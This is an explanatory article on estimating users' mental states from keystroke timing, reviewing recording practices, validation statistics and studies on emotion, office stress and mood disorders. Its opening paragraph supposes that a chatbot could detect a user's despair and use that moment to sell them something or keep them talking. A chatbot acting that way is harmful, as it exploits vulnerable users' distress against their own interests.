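# Inferring Users' Mental States from Typing, and the Risk of Manipulation

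## What typing traces are and who records them

A typing trace consists of the text a person types and the times of their key presses, releases, pauses and deletions. Measurements of how someone types, apart from what they type, are called keystroke dynamics. Researchers use both the text and the timing to estimate mental states, meaning conditions that change over minutes to weeks, such as anger, fatigue, mental effort or a depressive episode. These estimates matter more now that people type at length to chatbots about their work, health and troubles. A system that could recognize when a user is in despair might steer them towards help. It might also use that moment to sell them something or keep them talking.

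Take an invented case. A chatbot asks a user how they are, and the user types back "im ok" and clicks the send button. The words come to five characters, mildly positive, with no capital and no apostrophe. The timing takes more room to write down. Here it is in milliseconds from the first key press:

| Key | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0 | 95 |
| m | 180 | 270 |
| space | 340 | 420 |
| s | 560 | 650 |
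| backspace | 1,850 | 1,940 |
| o | 2,150 | 2,280 |
| k | 2,260 | 2,350 |

Each row gives a hold time, which is the time between pressing a key and releasing it. It is 95 ms for the i, 90 ms for the m, and 95 ms on average over all seven keys. The inter-key interval is the time between one keystroke and the next, measured here from press to press. The log has six: 180, 160, 220, 1,290, 300 and 110 ms. Their mean is 377 ms and their median is 200 ms. Nearly all of the difference comes from the long wait before the backspace, so a researcher who reported only the mean would make this person look like a slow typist. A pause is an inter-key interval above a cut-off the researcher picks. The log contains one pause if the cut-off is one second and none if it is two.

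Typing speed also depends on what is counted. The user produced five characters in 2.35 seconds, about 128 a minute, but pressed seven keys, about 179 a minute. One of the seven keystrokes was a backspace, a rate of 14%.

*Keystroke Dynamics*, a survey of the field by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), lists six timings for two successive keystrokes. For the i and the m, these are the two hold times (95 and 90 ms), press to press (180), release to release (175), first press to second release (270) and first release to second press (85). All six come from just four clock readings, so three of them determine the other three. The choice of timing still matters when comparing papers, because some papers measure the interval between keys from release to press. By that measure, the interval between o and k is minus 20 ms, because the k was pressed before the o was released, as often happens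 in quick typing.

The log also records an s that the user typed and then deleted. They may have started to write "im sad" or "im so tired" and changed their mind, or a finger may have slipped. The log isn't enough to tell which, but someone who had only the sent message wouldn't know that the s was ever typed.

### From the keyboard to the model

On a web page, a script can detect every key press and release in the text box while the person is still writing. On a phone, a keyboard app that the user installs in place of the built-in one can record typing across many other apps. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* (Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore, 2023) describes how researchers use this kind of data to follow people's cognition in daily life. The software stores the times of presses and releases, the autocorrections and the general category of each key, but not the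 text. For the invented message "im ok", it would keep seven keystrokes, of which the third is a space and the fifth a backspace, and nobody could recover the words from them. A log that names every key, however, contains the whole text plus whatever the writer deleted.

The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, decides what happens next. Its script may send the timings to a server immediately, send a summary later, or never collect them. The operator can also run separate software on the data it receives, such as a program that sorts visitors into people and bots.

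A language model comes last in this chain and normally receives the least information. The operator's software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the message as sent, perhaps with the date or time, and the model replies based on that prompt. In the invented case, the new part of the prompt is "im ok". The prompt doesn't include the hold times, the pause or the lost s, although an operator could technically add them as text.

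Message times are a poor substitute for a keystroke log. If the chatbot's question appears at ten o'clock and the answer arrives forty seconds later, those forty seconds cover reading, thinking, typing and possibly a distraction, and nobody can work out from the two times alone how long each took. The operator may hold a detailed timing record that the model never receives, so what the operator can infer about a user may differ from what the model can infer.

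### Documented recording and its purposes

Privacy policies give only limited evidence of what companies record, as the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, shows. In early 2025 its policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical data it collected. In February 2025, Security Magazine took the phrase to mean behavioural biometrics, the recognition of people by how they act. *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*, in Tom's Guide, treated it as keystroke logging, which ordinarily means capturing what someone types, though a rhythm is only a matter of timing. South Korea's intelligence service went further and announced that DeepSeek collected "excessive" data, including chat logs and keystrokes (Kim, 2025, *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*).

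Within days the company had dropped the item from its privacy policy, in an update of 14 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. After South Korea's privacy regulator had investigated, the company said it had never collected typing patterns in any country and had added the clause prementurely, while still designing the service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported this explanation in April. The explanation is the company's own and contradicts the intelligence service, which may have relied on the policy. A vendor's test gives it some support. Privado's *How to comply with new rules for privacy assessments* reports that the DeepSeek app collected less than the policy declared, but does not report a specific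 check for typing rhythm.

As far as the published wording shows, DeepSeek has not restored the clause. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on disclosure, quotes the later list at length: device model, operating system, identifiers, language, crash reports, and "the features you use and the actions you take". Keystrokes are not on the list, though the last phrase could cover many kinds of data. The current policy, dated 10 February (DeepSeek, 2026), keeps the same categories of data. Its stated purposes for European users include running the service, training and improving the technology, and security. None of the stated purposes mentions users' mental states.

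TikTok still has such a clause. ConductAtlas' *Keystroke Pattern and Clipboard Content Collection*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the app automatically collects the patterns and rhythms of typing. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, note that its new American policy also covers data from interactions with AI. The words "patterns or rhythms" alone don't specify what the data is for. The same measurements could help spot a bot, recognize an account holder or guess at a mood.

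OpenAI runs checks on visitors to ChatGPT, and users on the forum Hacker News complained that they could not type until a check had finished. MyNameIsNickT, an account whose owner claimed to work on integrity at OpenAI, replied that the checks guard against bots, scraping and fraud and save scarce computing power for real users. The reply did not mention keystrokes. Another commenter asserted that the checks also use the way a visitor types, but someone else objected that outsiders cannot know what the checks examine. The claim about typing therefore has less support than the claim about security, because it comes from a commenter with no known link to OpenAI.

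The same discussion contains two accounts of text being transmitted before the user sends it, in order to provide a service. One user inspected ChatGPT's network traffic and found that each key press only generated a list of autocomplete suggestions. If a server generates the list, it must receive the draft, even if the user later abandons it. In *Option to Disable Autocomplete Suggestions in ChatGPT Windows App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked for a way to turn such suggestions off. Another commenter recalled helpdesk chats in which staff could watch customers type and delete words before sending a message, though one person's recollection doesn't show how common this was. The likely benefit is that staff can start on an answer before the customer sends the question.

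The numbers for ordinary web forms are much firmer. *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) measured what happens to email addresses that people type but never submit. A crawler visited the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. It typed a unique address into each form it found and moved to the next field without submitting the form. The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for the address. Tracking, marketing or analytics companies received it from 1,844 sites in the European crawl and 2,950 in the American one. On 52 sites, session-replay scripts, which record a visit so the site's owner can watch it later, also collected passwords. Senol and colleagues regard the password collection as accidental, and two of the companies fixed it after hearing from them. Advertisers do want the email addresses, because an address is a lasting identifier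 that lets them follow one person across sites and devices.

The crawl shows that text boxes on web pages can leak what people type before they press send, and on a large scale. It did not test whether sites stored key timings, and none of this involved inferring anyone's mood. Senol and colleagues had their crawler randomly vary how long it held each key and how long it waited between keys, to pass for a human. They evidently thought it likely enough that some sites check typing rhythm to detect bots.

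Only research studies, such as those Nguyen and colleagues review, record typing with the declared aim of estimating a mental condition, and their participants agree to the recording. According to Shadman and colleagues, commercial and academic work on keystroke dynamics has for several decades been intended mainly to verify or identify the person at the keyboard.

### States, traits and self-report

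Typing can identify people because it differs so much between them and stays fairly stable within each person. Shadman and colleagues describe an experiment by Mondal and Bours on 64 students who typed at least 500 keystrokes in each of three online exams. The best method matched typing to the right student with 89.7% accuracy. These individual differences make it harder to infer moods from timing, because a passing state has to show up as a small change in a person's usual pattern.

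The signature has many causes. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* (Viviani, Liso and Craighero, 2025) reviews the research on phones. People who type with two thumbs are faster when successive letters fall to different thumbs, a benefit that one-finger typists don't get. Two-thumb typists, at least, also type common letter pairs faster than rare ones. On an unfamiliar keyboard layout, people have to look for the keys. In a study of more than 1,300 students, skill was associated with more daily typing, more years of practice, using more fingers and looking at the keys less. Someone who borrows a phone, or holds a coffee in one hand, will type with different inter-key intervals even if their mental state hasn't changed. Viviani and colleagues also criticize the field's lack of standard metrics and protocols, which makes it hard to pool results.

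Psychologists distinguish temporary states from lasting traits such as extraversion. A person who is usually calm can be furious one afternoon. A study can easily confuse states with traits. If anxious participants type more slowly than the others, their slower typing may reflect how anxious they were that day, how anxious they generally are, or their age.

To test whether typing reveals a person's mental state, researchers need another way to know that state. No instrument measures sadness directly, so most studies rely on self-report, usually a questionnaire, and judge the software's accuracy against it. There is a decent case for this, since people have access to their own feelings that nobody else has, and clinicians also rely heavily on patients' answers to make a diagnosis.

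People answer a questionnaire about the past two weeks by summarizing from memory, so their answers cannot label four minutes of anger on a particular day. Momentary questionnaires partly solve this by prompting people on their phones at set times of day to rate how they feel now. Nguyen and colleagues credit this method with less recall bias, but participants tire of it. Some studies prompt people up to six times a day, and compliance varies. If people skip the prompts on their worst days, which seems plausible, the data will miss the states of most interest.

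People also use rating scales differently, so one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. Some don't want to say how they feel. If the user who typed "im ok" was miserable but later ticked "fine" on the researcher's form, software that detected the misery would be marked wrong. Software trained on self-report learns to predict what people will answer on the form, which is usually but not always close to how they feel.

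### How to read the scores

Most validation studies report one of two numbers. The first is a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that can be accounted for by a linear relation with the other. If backspace rate and self-reported stress had a correlation of 0.3, backspace rate would account for 9% of the variation in stress.

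Random measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both the typing measure and the questionnaire have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. A weak correlation can therefore come from an unreliable questionnaire. The formula covers only random error, so it doesn't account for people who consistently hide how they feel.

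The second number, the AUC, is used in studies that sort cases into two groups, such as stressed and calm. The software scores each typing session, and sessions above a chosen threshold count as stressed. A lower threshold catches more stressed sessions but also wrongly flags more calm ones. Plotting the share of stressed sessions caught against the share of calm sessions wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, produces a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a random stressed session scores above a random calm one. Suppose three stressed sessions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four calm ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The stressed session scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

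Software with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUC ignores the base rate, the share of people who have the condition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are depressed, and the software flags 80% of them and 20% of the rest. It flags 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly, so only about one alarm in six is right. Accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 95% of these users but miss all 50 who are depressed.

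Finally, a typing score can be used to compare different people (a between-person test) or to compare someone with their own past (a within-person test). In a between-person comparison, one study in the review by Nguyen and colleagues found longer keystroke latencies on average in patients with multiple sclerosis than in healthy participants. The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose Ana's inter-key interval averages 150 ms when she is rested, with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and Ben's averages 300 ms. If Ana's rises to 180 ms one evening, it is three standard deviations above her own average. A rule that calls anyone slower than 200 ms tired would miss her and flag Ben every day. Nguyen and colleagues favour long-term phone recording partly because a single laboratory visit supplies only a snapshot, and fluctuation within one person can be an early sign of cognitive decline.

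Comparing different people can give the opposite result from comparing the same person at different times. For example, faster typists may be more stressed on average because practised typists have more stressful jobs, even though stress slows each person's typing.

The meaning of a study's score therefore depends on how the study splits its data. If a researcher trains the software on a random selection of sessions and tests it on the rest, the same people can appear in both sets. The software can then learn to recognize Ben by his typing rhythm and predict low mood because he usually reports it, scoring well without detecting any change in him. The exam experiment suggests that recognizing him is not hard. Testing only on people left out of the training data rules this out, and is the right test for a product that must work for new users from the first day. But it does not show that the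 software can track changes in one person's mood. To show that, a researcher has to train on a person's earlier weeks, test on the later ones, and check that the estimates change when the person's own answers do.

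## Reading emotion and mental effort from keystroke timing

Typing a message involves deciding what to say, finding the words, moving the fingers and checking the result. A mental state could interfere with any of these steps, so there are good reasons to expect it to affect keystroke timing. But these reasons don't all imply the same change in timing, and the effects have mostly looked weaker in stricter tests.

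### Why a mental state might change typing

Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Arousal might affect the fingers directly. According to one theory, stress adds random variation, called neuromotor noise, to the signals that control the muscles, which makes movements less accurate unless the person slows down. A stressed typist could therefore make more mistakes at the same speed, or type more slowly with the same number of mistakes. In a simulated office, stressed participants did make more typing mistakes, according to ETH Board's *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click*. Fatigue should instead make inter-key intervals longer and less regular, because tired people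 react more slowly and lose concentration more often.

Mental effort should show up mainly in pauses, because people often stop typing while they plan. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) summarizes research showing that pause lengths form a mixture of several distributions, probably because a pause between letters involves different mental work from a pause between sentences. Writers who pause longer between sentences also produce shorter but better-formed bursts of text, so a long pause can be a sign of good planning. *TypeShift* (2021), which presents a tool for visualizing typing, attributes pauses both to searching for a word and to concentrating more closely on the task.

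In the invented message "im ok", the 1,290 ms pause before the backspace is as ambiguous as the backspace itself. The user may have been searching for a word, concentrating or looking away from the screen.

### Classifiers with high scores

Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011), in *Identifying emotional states using keystroke dynamics*, collected keystrokes and self-reports from people outside the lab and trained classifiers for 15 states. Each classifier decided only whether a state such as sadness was present. The best ones, for confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness, were right 77 to 88% of the time. Those for anger and excitement reached 84%.

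An advantage of this study is that the participants' feelings arose naturally rather than in reaction to something in a laboratory. But it had only 12 participants, as Maalej, Kallel and Sanchez Medina note in *Investigating Keystroke Dynamics and their Relevance for Real-time Emotion Recognition* (2022). The study's abstract also doesn't specify whether the same person's typing was in both the training and the test data. If it was, the classifiers may have partly recognized the participants, so the scores don't show that the method works on people whose typing wasn't in the training data.

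Maalej and colleagues report a higher figure, 93.9%, for their own data set, EmoSurv. Visitors to a website watched film clips and typed before and after them. A scene of domestic violence was meant to make them angry, a crying boy to make them sad, a nature video to calm them, and funny cats and babies to make them happy. After cleaning, the data set covered 88 people. The classifiers predicted the emotion from a single row of data containing the timings of up to three successive keys.

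The best classifier was right 37.6% of the time on the raw timings. Judging by the agreement statistic in the same table, chance alone would have given about 28%. Two changes to the data produced nearly all of the rise from 37.6% to 93.9%.

The researchers first rescaled each person's timings separately for each emotional task, which doubled accuracy to about 76%. This increase is suspicious because the rescaling gives every task the same average, which should remove any general speeding up or slowing down between emotions. The rescaled numbers probably contained some trace of the task they came from. A chatbot operator couldn't copy this step without already knowing where one emotion ended and the next began.

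The researchers then randomly sampled the rescaled rows with replacement, which produced many exact duplicates. They split the rows into ten parts after this step and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The procedure did not keep each person's rows together, so the same people, as well as copies of the same row, could be in both the training and the test data. If the new set was as large as the old one, about 59% of the test rows had an exact copy in the training data. A classifier that looks up the most similar known row would get all of these right. On text that participants composed themselves, such a classifier was 73% accurate before the duplication. The copies alone should have raised its accuracy to about 89%, and the actual figure was 88%.

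A classifier trained on EmoSurv could also detect what participants typed instead of their mood. For part of the data, participants copied out a passage related to the clip they had just watched, with words typical of the intended emotion, and some letter pairs are faster to type than others.

### Small effects in controlled experiments

In *The influence of emotion on keyboard typing* (Lee, Tsui and Hsiao, 2014), 27 students looked at 60 pictures chosen to produce a range of feelings. After each picture, they all typed the same digits, 24357980, on the number pad, then rated their valence and arousal. Hold times varied with valence, the error rate varied with arousal, and the interval from releasing one key to pressing the next varied with both.

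Valence accounted for 64% of the variation in hold time that remained after Lee and colleagues removed the differences between people. In their table, the variation between people is more than 200 times the variation due to valence. They conclude that emotional effects are small compared with individual differences, which would also explain why software can still identify people by their typing when their mood changes. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the same table contains a negative sum of squares, which is impossible.

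Lee, Tsui and Hsiao reported a similar experiment with 52 students and 63 sounds in *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing* (2015). This time hold time varied with arousal but not with valence, and errors didn't vary reliably with either. Hold time averaged 108.8 ms when participants reported low arousal and 106.7 ms when they reported high arousal, a difference of about 2 ms against a standard deviation of about 24 ms. After individual differences were removed, arousal accounted for 9% of the variation in hold time and 11% of the variation in the intervals between keys.

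These results exclude 11 participants whose ratings hardly changed from one sound to the next. When Lee and colleagues included them, the effect on hold time remained but the effect on the intervals disappeared. They discuss this and leave readers to judge how much weight to give the result.

Practice had a much larger effect than emotion. Before the experiment, the students typed the digits repeatedly for 40 seconds. During this practice, the average hold time fell by 8 ms, four times the difference between high and low arousal, and the interval between keys fell from 216 to 125 ms.

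Neither experiment can show how strong feelings affect typing, and a furious person may type quite differently from the participants. The pictures and sounds lasted six seconds each and, according to the researchers, left participants annoyed or alarmed but not angry or sad.

### How much one measurement can reveal

A short calculation shows how well a program could guess someone's state from effects of this size. Assume that two states are equally likely and that a measurement such as hold time follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in each. Let d be the difference between the two averages divided by that standard deviation. The program is right most often if it uses a threshold halfway between the averages. Each average is then d/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so the program is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution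 below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

The best possible accuracy is about 54% (Φ(0.1)) when d = 0.2 and about 69% (Φ(0.5)) when d = 1. For a program that doesn't know the typist, the hold times in the sound experiment give a d of about 0.09 and so an accuracy of 52%, barely better than chance.

Personal baselines help because they reduce the standard deviation. Suppose tiredness adds 20 ms to a person's average inter-key interval, and this average also varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 20 ms. Usual averages vary much more between people, with a standard deviation of 98 ms. Without a baseline for the person, the two kinds of variation combine to √(20² + 98²) = 100 ms, so d is 20/100 = 0.2. With a baseline, only the variation between sessions remains, so d is 20/20 = 1. A program can then use the same 20 ms of slowing to tell whether the person is tired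 with 69% accuracy instead of 54%.

Averaging four independent sessions in the same state halves the variation between sessions. If the program has a baseline for the person, this raises d to 2 and the accuracy to 84%. Without a baseline, the extra sessions make almost no difference, because averaging them doesn't reduce the much larger variation between people.

Combining several measurements can also help. Twenty-five independent measurements with a d of 0.2 each would have a combined d of 1. Keystroke measurements are far from independent, though, because many of them are calculated from the same few timestamps.

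By the same formula, the accuracies of 77 to 88% in the field study by Epp and colleagues would require a combined d of about 1.5 to 2.3, if each state was present in half of the test cases. The effect could be that large because real feelings may be much stronger than the reaction to a six-second sound, and several measurements together provide more information than hold time alone. But classifiers that had learned to recognize the participants would also produce similar accuracies.

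### Mental effort while prompting a language model

Mental effort seems easier to detect from typing than emotion. In *Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction*, Schütz, Cherif and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people as they wrote prompts for a language model, for easy or hard tasks, on a desktop computer or a phone. On hard tasks, people pressed more keys, typed more slowly, paused more and reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was. The device mattered less, though input was slightly shorter and slower on phones.

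*Typing Fast versus Typing Slow* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Participants did a simple typing task with more and with less mental engagement, and they typed significantly more slowly when they were more engaged. Because each person was compared only with themselves, differences in typing skill can't explain the result.

These average differences between conditions don't show how often a program could correctly identify an individual overloaded user. Some of the slowing may also have come from the wording rather than the effort, if the hard tasks needed longer and more complicated prompts. Hesitation can also depend on how well someone knows the subject, which is why other researchers try to infer expertise from typing.

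Typing did not predict how useful the participants found the model's output. This makes sense, because someone can struggle over a prompt and still get an excellent answer. An operator with keystroke timings might notice that a user is working hard, but would still have to ask whether the answer helped.

### Stress in real offices

Researchers at ETH Zurich have tested the detection of office stress both in the laboratory and in the field, which is rare for a single group. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023) describes their study of people working in a simulated office. Models based on mouse and keyboard data reached an average F1 score of 0.625 for levels of perceived stress. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. Mouse and keyboard data seemed to work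 better than heart rate variability. In a press report, *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023), the mathematician Mara Naegelin called typing and mouse movement "a better predictor of how stressed we feel" than heart rate.

The group then studied employees in real workplaces. In *One does not fit all*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) followed 36 office employees for eight weeks and collected mouse, keyboard and heart data along with self-reported stress. They tested their general models by training on 35 employees and predicting the stress of the remaining one, repeating this for each employee. The rank correlation between predicted and reported stress was 0.078, or 0.096 when the models also used the order of measurements over time. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

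Personal models did better. In *One does not fit all*, models trained on one employee's own mouse and keyboard data reached an average correlation of 0.188. The researchers tested them on separate blocks of time, which makes it harder for a model to score well just because neighbouring hours are similar. With the best combination of model and data, the average rose to 0.296, or about 9% of the variation. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since picking the best of many combinations favours lucky ones. The gain from personal models is consistent with the calculation with d, but the correlation is still far too weak for a model to tell an employee reliably how stressed they are on a given afternoon.

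Finnish researchers had similar difficulties in two pilots with 38 and 19 office workers. Their software logged mouse movements, typing tempo and switches between applications for two to five months, but not which keys people pressed, apart from Delete and Backspace. In *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies*, Kallio, Kinnula and colleagues (2024) report that measures taken from earlier research did not correlate well with the workers' own reports of stress. They suspect this is because the earlier studies mostly measured people in a laboratory for a few hours at most. Measures that worked for one person also failed for another.

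Vanttola, Vildjiounaite and colleagues (2024), in *Different Methods to Detect Stress in Knowledge Workers*, analysed five months of data from 38 workers, apparently those from the first pilot. Workers who began with more psychological distress and a greater need for recovery later reported more stress. Some of their mouse measurements changed over the following months, but their keyboard measurements did not.

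The most favourable results from these pilots come from Mad@Work's *Pilot Evaluation* (2022), a report by the project that ran them. Its models distinguished stress from no stress with 72% accuracy for single days and 84% for periods that the report calls quartiles. They used computer activity as a whole, not just typing, and needed 30 self-reports from each user. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the workers reported stress. The figures also cover only 57 of the 74 people recruited. Some of the others spent so much time in meetings that they produced too little computer data, although a day of back-to-back meetings may well be stressful.

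The Finnish research centre VTT concludes in its project summary, *mental wellbeing management and productivity boosting in the work*, that stress shows in computer use, but that the signs vary too much from person to person for a generic model to be viable. VTT later developed a tool that looks for unusual mouse movements, though the evidence that mouse movements reveal stress is mixed. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (2021), Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues gave 994 people mouse tasks under high or low stress and found no clear relationship between stress and mouse use.

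### Other reasons typing changes

A program that detects a change in someone's typing still has to identify the cause correctly. In *Identify user features impacting keystroke, mouse and touchscreen dynamics*, Yang and Qin (2025) surveyed 107 people about what affects how they use these devices. They identified seven important influences: gender, skill with the device, language proficiency, habits of hand use, familiarity with the software, urgency of the task and emotion. A questionnaire can't establish how large each influence is, but the results show that emotion is only one of many possible explanations.

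Some of these influences are lasting, and a personal baseline removes much of their effect. People who write in a second language may pause to find a word or check its spelling, and a program trained on native speakers could misclassify these pauses as signs of mental effort or distress. A tremor or stiff fingers can lengthen hold times and produce extra key presses. Even with a baseline, a program may misclassify a day of worse joint pain as a bad mood.

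Other influences change too suddenly for a baseline to adjust to them. Someone who moves from a laptop to a phone, or gets a new keyboard, needs a new baseline. The practice effect in the sound experiment suggests that the first minutes on unfamiliar keys are especially misleading. Autocorrect fixes mistakes the user would otherwise have deleted, so the user backspaces less without typing more accurately. Accepting a suggested word enters several characters with one tap, which a program that counts characters per minute will record as a burst of speed.

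Dictation removes most of the timing data because the words arrive without key presses. If people dictate more when they are tired or their hands hurt, keystroke data will be missing for the periods a researcher wants to study. Pasted text creates a similar gap.

The task a person is doing is the hardest influence on typing to separate from their mental state, because the two often change together. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021) raise this problem for mouse data in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, because a difficult task may cause both the stress and the change in behaviour. Similarly, an employee who spends a stressful day filling in a spreadsheet against a deadline will type differently than on a day of writing emails, even if stress has no effect on their typing. A personal model could agree quite well with the employee's reports of stress by learning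 to recognize spreadsheet days, but it would then fail on a relaxed day with a spreadsheet. Studies that use phone typing to follow depression and mania face a version of this problem, since people's activities change along with their mood. To rule it out, a researcher has to record the same person doing the same task in different states, which is easy when the task is typing eight digits on a number pad and much harder when it is ordinary conversation.

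## Testing phone typing as a sign of depression and mania

Episodes of depression and mania last for days or months, so researchers can wait for someone's state to change instead of trying to change it with pictures or sounds. These studies use digital phenotyping, which means estimating a person's health or behaviour from data their devices collect in daily life. Participants type on a replacement keyboard that records timing but not text. Software reduces each week of typing to a few numbers, such as the average time between key presses and the share of key presses that were backspaces. Researchers then compare these numbers with a clinician's rating of the person's symptoms at the end of the week.

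Much of this research concerns bipolar disorder, in which people have repeated episodes of depression and of mania, a state of elevated mood and high energy with little need for sleep. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, points out that these episodes mostly happen between appointments, when no clinician is there to notice them. A phone that detected an episode early could prompt someone to call the patient.

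### The first BiAffect study

BiAffect is a keyboard app from the University of Illinois at Chicago. In *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata* (2018), Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues gave 19 people with bipolar disorder Android phones with this keyboard, to use as their main phones for eight weeks. The keyboard stored the time of every key press, but recorded which key was pressed only for the space bar and backspace. It also recorded how the phone moved during the five seconds after each press. Once a week, trained staff phoned the participants and rated their depression and mania on two standard scales.

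One participant never activated the app, two deleted it early, and seven others typed with it in fewer than four of the weeks. The analysis covers the remaining nine people, eight of them women, with an average age of 49. Eight of the nine had at least four episodes of illness a year. Together they produced 626,641 keystrokes, but the number of weekly observations, 64, matters more for the statistics.

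Zulueta and colleagues summarized each week in seven measurements: the average time between keystrokes, the backspace rate, the autocorrect rate, the number of typing sessions, their average length, the phone's movement, and how closely the hours of typing matched the person's usual pattern. These measurements accounted for 41% of the variation in depression ratings. The figure rose to 63% when the model also used each person's own level of depression.

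A person's own level is a fixed number of points that the model adds to or subtracts from every prediction for that person. If Ben's ratings are usually five points higher than the model would predict from his typing, it adds five points every week. These corrections account for the extra 22%. But the model can learn Ben's correction only from his clinical ratings, so the 41% figure is the one that applies to a new user. Someone who guessed the average rating every time would be off by roughly 6.3 points, the standard deviation of the ratings. The typing and movement measurements reduce this error to about 4.8 points, and the personal corrections reduce it to about 3.8.

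The 41% may also overstate how well typing tracks changes within one person. The model used raw measurements rather than departures from each person's average, so some of the 41% may reflect stable differences between the nine participants.

For mania, the seven measurements accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings, which were log-transformed to make their distribution less lopsided. Adding each person's own level made no difference. Adjusting for the number of measurements lowers the 34% to 26%. The adjustment is needed because even random numbers fit some of the variation by chance. With 64 independent observations, seven columns of random numbers would account for 11% on average (7/63). All of these percentages measure how well the models fitted the data used to build them, so they would probably be lower for new people or later weeks.

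In weeks with higher depression ratings, participants typed more slowly, triggered autocorrect more often, moved the phone more and had more typing sessions. The researchers had expected fewer sessions, since depressed people tend to withdraw. They suggest that texting may feel like a safer form of contact to someone who is lonely and withdrawn. Higher mania ratings went with more phone movement and fewer backspaces, perhaps because people in that state check themselves less. The time of day when people typed was unrelated to either rating, which surprised the researchers because both conditions disturb sleep.

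### Other work with the same keyboard

Several other papers used data from the same study, so they are not independent tests of its findings. Kutcher and colleagues describe two of them. Cao and colleagues used a neural network to identify bipolar depression with 90% accuracy. Stange and colleagues found that people whose typing speed varied more from day to day later had worse depression, but not worse mania.

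Ross, Demos and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic smartphone keyboard typing reflects processing speed and executive function*, looked for how depression might slow typing. They studied 11 people with bipolar disorder and 8 without, who regularly took a phone test in which they joined numbers and letters in alternating order. The test measures attention, speed of thought and the ability to switch between tasks. People took longer on it in weeks when they were more depressed than usual, and slower typists also took longer. This makes it plausible that depression slows typing by slowing thought. However, the link between typing and the test was about six times as strong in comparisons between different people (a standardized effect of 0.189) as in comparisons of the same person at different times (0.032).

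A later study of people with mood disorders, *Keying Into Cognition*, found the opposite within-person effect: people did better on the test when they typed more slowly than usual. The proposed explanation is that people in a hurry also rush through the test, make mistakes and lose time correcting them. The study had no usable measure of typing errors to check this.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, used BiAffect for up to four weeks with a new, larger group of 101 adults with mood disorders, mostly major depression, and 27 healthy adults. Backspaces made up 16.5% of key presses among the patients and 14.5% among the healthy participants, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .11).

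The researchers then sorted everyone into three groups by backspace rate and found links with symptoms. The middle group had higher depression ratings than the low group, but the high group did not. Both the middle and high groups had higher mania ratings than the low group, whereas the 2018 study had linked mania to fewer backspaces.

These groups call for caution because Liu and colleagues chose how many to use partly by checking how well each option matched the participants' diagnoses. That makes it less surprising that the groups then differed in symptoms. The high group also contained only nine people. Its odds of a higher score for elevated mood were 16 times those of the low group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 205, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

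### A much larger study of adolescents

Braund, O'Dea and colleagues (2023), in *Associations Between Smartphone Keystroke Metadata and Mental Health Symptoms in Adolescents*, analysed data from 934 pupils, aged about 14, in the Future Proofing study, a large mental health study in Australian schools. On their phones, the pupils copied as much of a passage as they could in 30 seconds and wrote 200 to 250 characters on a given topic. Within the two weeks before these tasks, they had filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, distress and insomnia.

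Braund and colleagues expected depressed pupils to type more slowly, but if anything, pupils with more symptoms typed slightly faster. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one correlation in the whole sample remained significant, between distress and the time from pressing one key to releasing the next. The correlation was 0.07, so it accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. They also trained several kinds of model on 80% of the pupils and tested them on the other 20%, but the models could not predict symptoms from typing.

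These results don't refute the BiAffect study, because the two studies tested different people in different ways. The BiAffect participants were middle-aged adults with frequent episodes of illness, while only 17% of the pupils scored above the cut-off for depression. BiAffect recorded weeks of ordinary phone use, but the pupils typed for only a few minutes. They were told to be quick for part of that time, which may have hidden the hesitations that depression could cause. Trained interviewers rated the adults' symptoms, while the pupils rated their own.

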